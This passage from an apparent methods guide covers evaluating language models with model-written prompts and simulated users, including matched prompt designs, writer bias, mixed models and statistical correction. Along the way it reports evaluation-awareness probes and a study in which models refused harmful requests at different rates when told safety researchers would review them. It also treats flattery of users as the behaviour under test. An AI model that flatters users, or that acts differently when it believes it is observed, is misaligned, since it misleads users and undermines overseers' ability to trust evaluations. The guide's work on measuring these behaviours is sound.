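| Ordinary query cut to a human length | 11 | 0.071 |
| Retrained model | 12 | 0.014 |

After retraining, the simulated user's overestimate of how well search works for people was too small to distinguish from zero. The ordinary simulated user's overestimate had hidden cases where people's searches failed. The human queries found nothing relevant on 86% of the 2024 questions. On those same questions, the ordinary simulated user found a relevant passage 57% of the time, and the retrained one 14% of the time. On a smaller set from 2023, where the human queries worked better, none of the simulated users showed a detectable bias.

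Prompting changed the length of the simulated users' messages but did not make them ask for what people asked for. The brief queries were shorter than the human ones but retrieved almost none of the same passages. Showing the model real messages as examples brought the average length to 12.3 words, but a classifier could still separate the simulated messages from human ones with an AUC of 0.94. No prompt brought the AUC below about 0.85.

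The team trained a small model on human-written messages from the programme, which lowered the AUC to 0.45, close to chance. They then repeatedly had the model write several candidate messages and trained it further on those that a classifier rated most human, but this made little difference to the AUC.

Three people also tried to pick out the simulated user in 30 pairs, where guessing would be right 15 times on average. They identified the ordinary version 28 to 30 times, but the retrained one only 4 to 11 times. They usually mistook the retrained model for the person, so it may have seemed more human than the human writers. But it had learned from questions by the same organisers, and it might imitate other users less well.

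### When a ranking survives

Despite the unrealistic messages, AutoSim's rankings of search systems were close to those based on NIST's relevance judgements. The usual measure of agreement is Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

Twelve systems form 66 pairs. If two rankings agree on 63 pairs and disagree on 3, tau is (63 − 3) / 66, or 0.91. AutoSim's tau was 0.91 on the 2024 and 2025 questions and 0.66 on the 2023 questions. It was less reliable at ranking systems of similar quality. Among the six closest systems in 2023, tau fell to 0.33, a value that could easily be due to chance.

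The ranking was still correct because it did not depend on the simulated user's wording. Every system searched with versions of the same human-written questions, and a model then judged how satisfied a user would be with the passages. The model's judgments were about as good without a description of the user. The overestimate came from a separate experiment, in which the simulated user wrote the queries. AutoSim therefore doesn't show that rankings stay correct when an unrealistic user's messages determine what the systems do.

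When simulated users are more cooperative than real ones, a ranking of targets is safest if the bias is similar for every target, but cooperative users are likely to help some targets more than others. For example, suppose target A asks for missing details and succeeds 80% of the time, whether or not the first message was complete. Target B guesses the missing details, and succeeds 85% of the time with a complete message and 40% without one. If 60% of real users leave something out, B's real success rate is 0.4 × 85% + 0.6 × 40% = 58%, which is lower than A's. With simulated users who always supply everything, B scores 85% and beats A.

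Simulated users may rank search systems wrongly even when a classifier can't distinguish them from real users. *SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) found a correlation of only 0.09, across 48 cases, between how human simulated users appeared to a classifier and how well they ranked search systems. Differences in how far down the results users clicked had a stronger correlation with ranking quality, at 0.43 in absolute value. *Wrong Together* (2026) recommends checking levels and contrasts separately, since a simulation can be right about one and wrong about the other.

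### What to look for in the transcripts

Reading simulated conversations alongside some from the reference set can reveal many of these problems. A quick first check is whether the opening message contains the order number, the fault and the preferred refund, because the target then never has to ask for them. In the 50-task trial by Zhou and colleagues, people put 32% of their words into their first two messages, compared with 43% for GPT-5-mini with its ordinary instructions. This share also rises when a target solves the problem quickly, so researchers should read the openings as well as count the words.

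To check whether a simulated user pushes back, a researcher can find places where the target made a mistake, repeated a question or gave unwelcome advice, and read the user's next message. If the user apologises for the target's error, the target can recover too easily. In a test of flattery, if the user immediately accepts that he shouldn't have texted his ex-partner's mother, the conversation doesn't show whether the target would stand by its advice if he disagreed.

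Some assistant-like phrases are easy to search for. Zhou and colleagues counted "how may I help", "let me check" and "for verification purposes" as signs that the model playing the user had switched to the agent's role. Subtler signs include summarising the advice just received or offering the target a choice of next steps.

Simulated conversations tend to finish neatly, so their endings also need checking. The researcher can count how many end with thanks or a confirmed solution and how many simply stop, then compare the shares with those in her reference set. She should do this separately for each target. If simulated users never leave a target that keeps asking the same question, its success rate will include conversations that real users would have given up on.

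## Designing the experiment to separate the writer from the target

When the researcher studying flattery switched writer models, the rate she measured fell from 30% to 18%, and she couldn't tell why. To find out, she needs prompts that differ in known ways, several writers, and the same prompts for every target. The procedure below is for single messages. With an auditor or a simulated user, she can keep only the brief and the opening constant, so she should count each conversation as one observation.

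### Matched sets

She starts by drawing, say, 200 natural prompts at random from her reference set. For each one, the writer model produces two proxy prompts, a paraphrase and a fresh prompt. The paraphrase keeps the natural prompt's content but uses the writer's wording. The writer bases the fresh prompt on another model's short description of the natural prompt, without seeing the prompt itself.

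| Version | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Natural prompt | "cant sleep. she left tues, was i wrong to text her mum" |
| Paraphrase | "I can't sleep. She left on Tuesday. Was I wrong to text her mum?" |
| Fresh prompt | "My partner of six years moved out on Tuesday, and I texted her mother to explain my side. I only wanted to be honest. Was that wrong?" |

Suppose the target flatters the user in 12% of the natural prompts, 18% of the paraphrases and 28% of the fresh prompts. The 6 points between the natural prompts and the paraphrases come from the writer's wording, as long as the content stayed the same. The 10 points between the paraphrases and the fresh prompts come mostly from details that the writer added or left out, such as the six years and the honest motive. The total of 16 points is the writer's whole influence when somebody else has chosen the topic.

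To measure the effect of topic choice as well, she can add 200 prompts that the writer generates from the study's brief alone. If the target flatters 35% of those users, the further 7 points come mainly from the situations the writer tends to produce.

The first contrast is the hardest to isolate, because models change things they weren't asked to change. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied how much a text's sentiment affects its score from a reward model, which scores replies during training. GPT-4o rewrote negative texts as positive ones and vice versa, but it nearly always corrected the typing errors too, so comparing the original with the rewrite measured the effect of both changes at once.

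They solved this by rewriting each text twice. GPT-4o turns a negative text positive and then negative again, and they compare the two rewrites. GPT-4o has corrected the typing errors in both, so the corrections don't affect the comparison. The researcher could do the same with pleas for approval. She would have the writer add a plea to a natural prompt and then remove it, and compare the target's replies to those two versions.

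Reber and colleagues prove that this works under two conditions. The unrequested changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the outcome must simply add to the effect under study. The first condition is doubtful for style. The rewriting system in *PersonaFactory* readily made messages longer but barely made them shorter, so a writer that polishes a message may add material that it doesn't remove when it makes the message rough again.

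Double rewriting also measures the effect of the plea, not the writer, because both versions contain the writer's habits. To measure the writer's effect, she can compare the natural prompt with its double rewrite. The two should have the same signal load, so any difference in the replies comes from passing the message through the writer.

### Crossing style with signal load

Proxy prompts are often both more polished and more obvious than natural ones. To separate the effects of polish and obviousness, the researcher needs all four combinations for each scenario, including the two that a writer would seldom produce unless asked. The messages and flattery rates in this table are invented.

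| | Low load | High load |
|---|---|---|
| Casual style | "she left tues. i texted her mum. was that wrong" (10%) | "she left tues. i texted her mum. pls say i was right" (22%) |
| Polished style | "My partner left on Tuesday. I texted her mother. Was that wrong?" (14%) | "My partner left on Tuesday. I texted her mother. Please say I was right." (40%) |

Polishing the message adds 4 points when the load is low and 18 when it is high. That 14-point difference is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other. If she had compared only casual, subtle messages with polished, obvious ones, she would have seen a 30-point gap and been unable to tell how much came from each factor and how much from their interaction.

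Measuring the interaction as precisely as the average effects takes four times as many replies. If she divides *N* replies equally among the four cells, and a single reply has a standard deviation of σ, the standard error is 2σ/√*N* for the average effect of one factor and 4σ/√*N* for the interaction. With 1,000 replies and the rates above, these are about 2.6 and 5.2 percentage points. Using the same scenarios in all four cells reduces both errors somewhat.

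Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, shows how much omitting some combinations of purpose and format from the training data can affect a probe's results. Studies of evaluation awareness often train a linear probe on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, which differ in both purpose and format. Devbunova trained such a probe on Llama 3.1 8B and then applied it to the other two combinations. It classified 94.5% of real users' requests as tests after a model had rewritten them in a benchmark format, and it classified none of the conversational test items as tests. When Devbunova trained the probe on all four combinations, it classified 7.2% of the rewritten requests and 100% of the conversational test items as tests.

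The second probe's task may have been easier than those figures suggest. All the conversational test items came from one dataset and all the real requests from another, so the probe could have learned to tell the datasets apart. The researcher can avoid this problem by building all four cells from the same scenarios.

Devbunova also found that the rewriting model sometimes filled in the answer to the question it was reformatting. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the first probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests. Afterwards it classified 94–95% as tests, so the leaked answers had masked part of the effect of format.

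*Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that telling a model to change one idea in a text may subtly shift others, because the model has learned which ideas tend to occur together in real text. A writer told to make a user more distressed might also make him younger, lonelier or more apologetic. So having a model write the prompts doesn't by itself remove confounds.

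The researcher should check every rewrite before giving it to any target model. Two people who don't know which version they are reading can rate its load and style. Polishing should not change the load rating, and adding a plea should not change the style rating. The researcher should also compare the facts in each version to catch an added motive, a lost detail or a change in what the user wants.

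The researcher should decide in advance whether to match prompts for length. Devbunova's chat messages had a median of 113 characters and the benchmark questions 248, so she sampled chat messages to match the questions' lengths. In the flattery study, length is part of style, so matching it would remove some of the effect the researcher wants to measure. To measure the effect of length on its own, the researcher should vary it as a third factor.

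When one version fails the check, the experimenter should usually repair it rather than drop the whole set. Dropping only the faulty version would leave different scenarios in different cells. Dropping the whole set avoids this, but it shrinks the sample and probably skews it towards simpler requests. If each of three rewrites has a 75% chance of passing, about what *PersonaFactory* achieved on its strict check, only 42% of the sets remain (0.75³).

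She should also use more than one wording per cell, in case a result depends on a single phrase. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) did this in *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives*, a study of how models understand verb forms in stories. They combined three wordings of the instructions with ten layouts, which gave 30 versions of each prompt.

### Several writers, every target

With only one writer, the researcher can't measure how much the choice of writer affects the results. The experiment needs several writers, each writing prompts for the same scenarios, and every target has to answer all of the prompts.

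The first worked example, with invented numbers, shows what she gains. Suppose that the flattery rates obtained with different writers have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and that individual results for one writer's prompts have a standard deviation of 45 points. (A result is either 0 or 100, so its spread is always large.) With *W* writers and *n* prompts from each,

standard error = √(8² / *W* + 45² / (*W* × *n*)).

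The error for 1,000 prompts from one writer is √(64 + 2.0), or about 8.1 points. Splitting the same number of prompts equally among four writers nearly halves it, to √(16 + 2.0), or about 4.2 points. With a million prompts from one writer, the error would still be 8 points.

If setting up another writer takes as much money or effort as *c* prompts, the error for a given budget is smallest with about (45 / 8) × √*c* prompts per writer. When *c* is 100, that is about 56 prompts per writer, far fewer than most studies use.

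This calculation assumes that the writers are a random sample of possible writers, so four models from one developer provide less evidence than four from different developers. It also leaves out the error from any habit that all the writers share.

The researcher also can't borrow the 8 and the 45 from another study, because how much prompts matter can depend on the outcome measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) gave ten prompts to 12 models, 100 times each. The choice of prompt explained 36% of the variation in how original the ideas were but only 4% of the variation in how many ideas there were. A small pilot with her own measure is the safest guide, though four writers give only a rough estimate. If their rates have a standard deviation of 8 points, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about 4.5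 to 30 points.

To compare two targets, the experimenter needs to know whether the gap between them changes with the writer. In this invented example, two of the three writers are also the targets.

| Writer | Target A flatters | Target B flatters | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 35% | −15 points |
| Model B | 34% | 25% | +9 points |
| Model C | 28% | 30% | −2 points |

Each target looks better on the prompts it wrote. Averaged over the writers, A flatters 27% of users and B flatters 30%, but these averages don't justify reporting that A is better, because the ranking depends on which model wrote the prompts.

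Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts for a translation test, which all three then translated. An independent program scored the translations, and the models were ranked from 1 to 3. On average, each model placed between 0.09 and 0.24 ranks higher on its own texts than on the other two models' texts. When the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 ranks, and every model came first on its own test.

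Xu and colleagues worked mostly with languages that models write poorly, such as Bemba and Aymara. Gemini's texts in these languages often broke down into repetition, and the model that had written such a text translated it better than the other models did. English prompts about break-ups wouldn't have this fault, so the writer's advantage may well be smaller with them. Xu and colleagues couldn't measure the advantage properly in well-resourced languages, because all three models translated almost perfectly. *Silencer* (2025) used seven models as both writers and targets and attributes the bias to several causes, which suggests that fixing one feature of the prompts won't remove it.

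Before ranking the targets, the researcher should test whether the differences between their scores depend on which model wrote the prompts. If they do, she can still rank any two targets that come out in the same order with every writer. For the other pairs, she should report the results for each writer and leave the targets unranked, or use matched natural prompts to find out which writer's prompts come closest to real use.

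She should also repeat any surprising result on new prompts. In the self-published paper *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, Ratnaditya (2026) told models that safety researchers would review their answers. Claude Opus 4.7 then refused harmful requests about 34 points less often, while a Qwen3 model refused about 22 points more often. Ratnaditya had attributed the Qwen3 effect to the model's remarks about being tested, but the effect disappeared in a second sample that shared no prompts with the first.

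### A statistical model for the results

With several targets, writers and scenarios, a table of averages no longer shows what caused what. A mixed logistic model estimates all the influences at once. It is logistic because it predicts the log-odds of a yes-or-no outcome, and mixed because it treats some influences as fixed quantities of interest and others as random draws from a wider population. For the flattery study, it could be

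log-odds of flattery = baseline + target + writer + writer × target + scenario + scenario × target + prompt.

| Term | What it represents |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The log-odds of flattery for an average target, writer and scenario |
| Target | How much more or less this target flatters than the average target |
| Writer | How much this writer's prompts raise or lower flattery in all targets |
| Writer × target | How much more this writer's prompts affect this target than the others |
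| Scenario | How much this situation, such as texting an ex-partner's mother, invites flattery |
| Scenario × target | How much more this situation affects this target than the others |
| Prompt | What is peculiar to one message and affects every target that reads it |

She treats the target term as fixed because she wants to know about these particular models. For every other term except the baseline, she models the effects as following a bell curve centred on zero, and the software estimates the curve's width, or standard deviation. If the standard deviation for writers is 0.4 and the average writer gets a flattery rate of 30%, a writer one standard deviation above the average gets 39%, and a writer one below gets 22%.

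She should examine the writer × target term before ranking the targets. She can fit the model with and without it and test whether it improves the fit. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the writer makes no difference, especially with only three or four writers, so she should also report the term's estimated width and its uncertainty. Leaving the term out would mix consistent differences between writers with chance differences between prompts, and the margins of error for the targets would be too small. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) similarly warns that the leftover variation in its simpler model included interactions and should not be mistaken for random noise.

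For a ranking, she should first leave style and load out of the model, because they are part of a writer's influence. Adding them afterwards can show why the writers differ. She lets the effects of style, load and their combination vary by target, and checks how much the writer × target width shrinks. If it falls from 0.40 to 0.10, those features account for most of the disagreement between writers. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) uses the same comparison to find which features of a language explain why models solve mathematics problems better in some languages than others.

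A constant effect in log-odds is not constant in percentage points. If a writer adds 1 to the log-odds of flattery for two targets that would otherwise flatter 10% and 50% of users, their rates become 23% and 73%. The gap grows from 40 points to 50, though the order is unchanged. The researcher should therefore convert the results back into rates before claiming anything about the size of a gap.

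The prompt term is easy to forget because it seems minor. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small open models on 1,497 shared questions from 14 subjects. When the analysis included a term for the subject but none for the individual question, the standard error of the gap between two models was 1.57 points. Adding the question term reduced it to 1.30, because the analysis could then account for all six models having answered the same questions.

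Mandujano Reyes also recommends testing whether the targets differ at all before comparing them in pairs, and then correcting for the number of pairs. In a simulation of four equally good models, uncorrected tests found at least one false difference 19% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. Among the six real models, 5 of the 15 pairs seemed to differ before the correction and 3 after it.

In a small study, a mixed model can estimate a spread of zero even when the true spread is larger. This happened when Mandujano Reyes fitted one to simulated yes-or-no data in which related questions did give related answers. An estimate of zero for the writers may therefore only mean that there were too few of them. With three or four writers, it is often more honest to treat them as fixed effects and limit the conclusion to those writers.

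Which terms in the statistical model are treated as random depends on how far the researcher wants to generalise. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend mixed models for AI evaluation. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises their work, distinguishes a language model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all the similar questions someone might have asked. The second estimate has a wider margin of error, so two models can differ clearly on the fixed set but not on the wider one. When language models write the prompts, the researcher may also want to generalise from all the prompts these writers might have written to prompts that other writers would write. Conclusions about natural prompts would still require natural data.

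### Reweighting a skewed set of prompts

If the proxy prompts contain the wrong mix of signal loads, the researcher can give more weight to prompts from under-represented groups. Each prompt's weight is its group's share of the natural prompts divided by that group's share of the proxy prompts. The second worked example uses the invented shares from the discussion of signal load.

| Load | Proxy prompts | Weight of each | Total weight |
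|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 0.80 / 0.10 = 8 | 800 |
| Medium | 300 | 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5 | 150 |
| High | 600 | 0.05 / 0.60 = 0.083 | 50 |

The weighted mix is now right, but 100 prompts supply 80% of the result. A common approximation for what this costs is

effective sample = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights.

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / (100 × 8² + 300 × 0.5² + 600 × 0.083²), or about 154, so the 1,000 prompts give roughly the precision of 154 prompts with the natural mix. For target B in that example, which flattered 30% of users at low load, the reweighted rate of 26.4% has a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points. With 1,000 prompts in the natural mix, the standard error would have been about 1.4 points.

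It is easier to get the mix right when requesting the prompts. The researcher can rate a pilot batch and, if it has too few low-load messages, ask for more until she has about 800. She then needs reweighting only to correct small remaining differences.

Reweighting cannot correct for a kind of prompt that is missing from the test set. Suppose a fifth of real distressed users paste in a text message from the other person and ask nothing, but the writer never produced such a prompt. The weight for that group would be 0.20 divided by zero. If the reweighted rate for everyone else is 26.4%, the rate for all users could be anywhere from 21% (if the target never flatters the missing group) to 41% (if it always does). More prompts of the kinds she already has will not narrow that range.

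Reweighting can also magnify other biases. If the writer's low-load messages are still too polished, their bias gets a weight of 8.

### Correcting the rate with matched natural prompts

Matched pairs offer a way to correct for differences that nobody has rated. The researcher measures how far the proxy prompts mislead her where she has both versions, and subtracts that error everywhere:

corrected rate = rate on the large proxy set + (natural rate − proxy rate in the matched pairs).

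The third worked example is also invented. The target flatters the user in response to 30% of 2,000 proxy prompts. The researcher also has 200 natural prompts, each paired with a new proxy prompt, and gets these results.

| | Flattered on the proxy prompt | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattered on the natural prompt | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Did not | 40 | 136 | 176 |
| Total | 56 | 144 | 200 |

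The natural rate is 24 in 200, or 12%, and the proxy rate in the pairs is 28%. The corrected rate is 30% + (12% − 28%), or 14%.

This removes the bias but adds noise. Within a pair, the difference between the natural and the proxy result is +1 in 8 cases, −1 in 40 and 0 in the rest. Its average is −0.16 and its variance is 48 / 200 − 0.16², or 0.2144. The large proxy set adds a little uncertainty of its own, so

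standard error = √(0.2144 / 200 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 2,000) = 3.4 points.

The correction made her result worse than if she had discarded all 2,200 proxy prompts and used only the 200 natural ones. Those alone would have given an estimate of 12% with a standard error of √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200), or 2.3 percentage points.

To see when it helps, let *n* be the number of pairs and *N* the size of the large proxy set. Let σₙ and σₚ be the standard deviations of the natural and proxy results, and let ρ be the correlation between them within pairs. The squared standard errors are

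natural prompts alone: σₙ² / *n*

corrected rate: (σₙ² + σₚ² − 2ρσₙσₚ) / *n* + σₚ² / *N*.

The second is smaller than the first only if

ρ > (1 + *n* / *N*) × σₚ / (2σₙ).

In the example, the right-hand side is about 0.76, while the actual correlation is 0.32. The correction could not have been worthwhile at these rates, because the correlation would have been only 0.59 even if all 24 natural prompts that drew flattery had matching proxies that did so too. When the proxy prompts elicit a behaviour much more often than the natural ones, most of the proxy results are extra noise.

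The remedy is to apply only part of the correction. The estimate becomes

natural rate + λ × (rate on the large proxy set − proxy rate in the pairs),

where λ = 1 gives the full correction and λ = 0 ignores the proxy prompts. The standard error is smallest when λ = ρσₙ / (σₚ × (1 + *n* / *N*)), which is about 0.21 here. That gives a rate of 12.4% with a standard error of 2.2 points, slightly better than the natural prompts alone. The 2,200 proxy prompts have been worth about 20 extra natural ones. With a correlation of 0.8, they would have been worth nearly 280.

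This is a version of *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), the method usually combines a small labelled sample with a model's predictions for a large unlabelled one. An evaluator might have people grade 200 replies and a judge model grade 2,000, then use the replies graded by both to correct the judge. In the flattery study, the target's response to a proxy prompt serves as the prediction, and its response to the natural prompt serves as the label. *PPI++* (2023) added the weight λ because the full correction can be less precise than using the labelled sample alone. It describes the estimate with the best λ as never worse than the estimate from the labelled sample. But she has to estimate λ from the same 200 pairs, so this holds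 only approximately in small samples, and is a poor guide when only two or three natural prompts show the behaviour.

The 2,000 prompts in the large proxy set must also come from the same procedure as the proxies in the pairs, so the writer must work from descriptions of 2,000 other natural prompts drawn from the same reference set. If the writer invented them from the brief instead, the researcher would measure the error for one kind of proxy prompt and subtract it from the results for another.

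Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, linked synthetic texts to real ones by having GPT-4o write each synthetic text from one real text. They used the texts to estimate, for example, how expressions of uncertainty affect the perceived politeness of online requests. Synthetic data alone gave badly biased estimates. Combining it with a small set of human-labelled texts and the model's labels for the rest gave the most accurate estimates in all eight analyses, with the largest gains when human labels were scarcest. A version based on PPI++ gained nothing from the synthetic texts in five of the eight, so the method of combining the data also matters. According to their theory, uninformative synthetic data does no harm in large samples, but they warn that the method's margins of error may be too narrow in very small ones.

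In their tasks, the expensive part was human labelling, but sending a natural prompt to the target costs the researcher almost nothing. If she is allowed to send all 2,200 natural prompts, she should do that and skip the proxies. The correction is useful when she can't, for instance if a company releases descriptions of 2,200 conversations but gets permission to share only 200 of the actual messages.

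The pairs are worth using even when the corrected rate isn't, because they show that this writer's prompts overstate flattery by 16 points, with a standard error of about 3.3 points. Without matching, the same 400 prompts would have given a standard error of 3.9 points.

### What to report

Other researchers can judge how much the writer influenced a result only if they know how the prompts came about. A report should include:

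- the writer's exact name and version, its settings and the date, and whether it shares a developer with any target or judge
- the full instructions and examples it received, including any description of the behaviour under test
- every filter and selection rule, whether it used the target's replies, and when the researchers chose it
- how many prompts each filter discarded, with a sample of them, so that readers can see whether it favoured obvious cues
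- the comparison with the reference set on topic, style and signal load, and where the reference set came from
- results for each writer and target separately, and not only the average, with margins of error that include the variation between writers

The prompts are also worth publishing, but the researcher should keep some private. Later models may train on the published prompts, and she can use the private ones to check whether those models' scores on the published set still measure the same thing.

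How much of this procedure a study needs depends on its claim.

| Claim | Minimum checks |
|---|---|
| The behaviour can occur | Someone reads the transcript and confirms that a user could plausibly send the prompt and that it doesn't request the behaviour |
| It occurs at a certain rate in use | A suitable reference set; the natural mix of topics and loads; matched natural prompts to measure the bias; several writers |
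| One factor changes it | Versions that differ only in that factor; blind checks of the rewrites; many scenarios and more than one writer |
| One model does it more than another | The same prompts for every target; several writers, including some unrelated to the targets; a test of writer × target before ranking |
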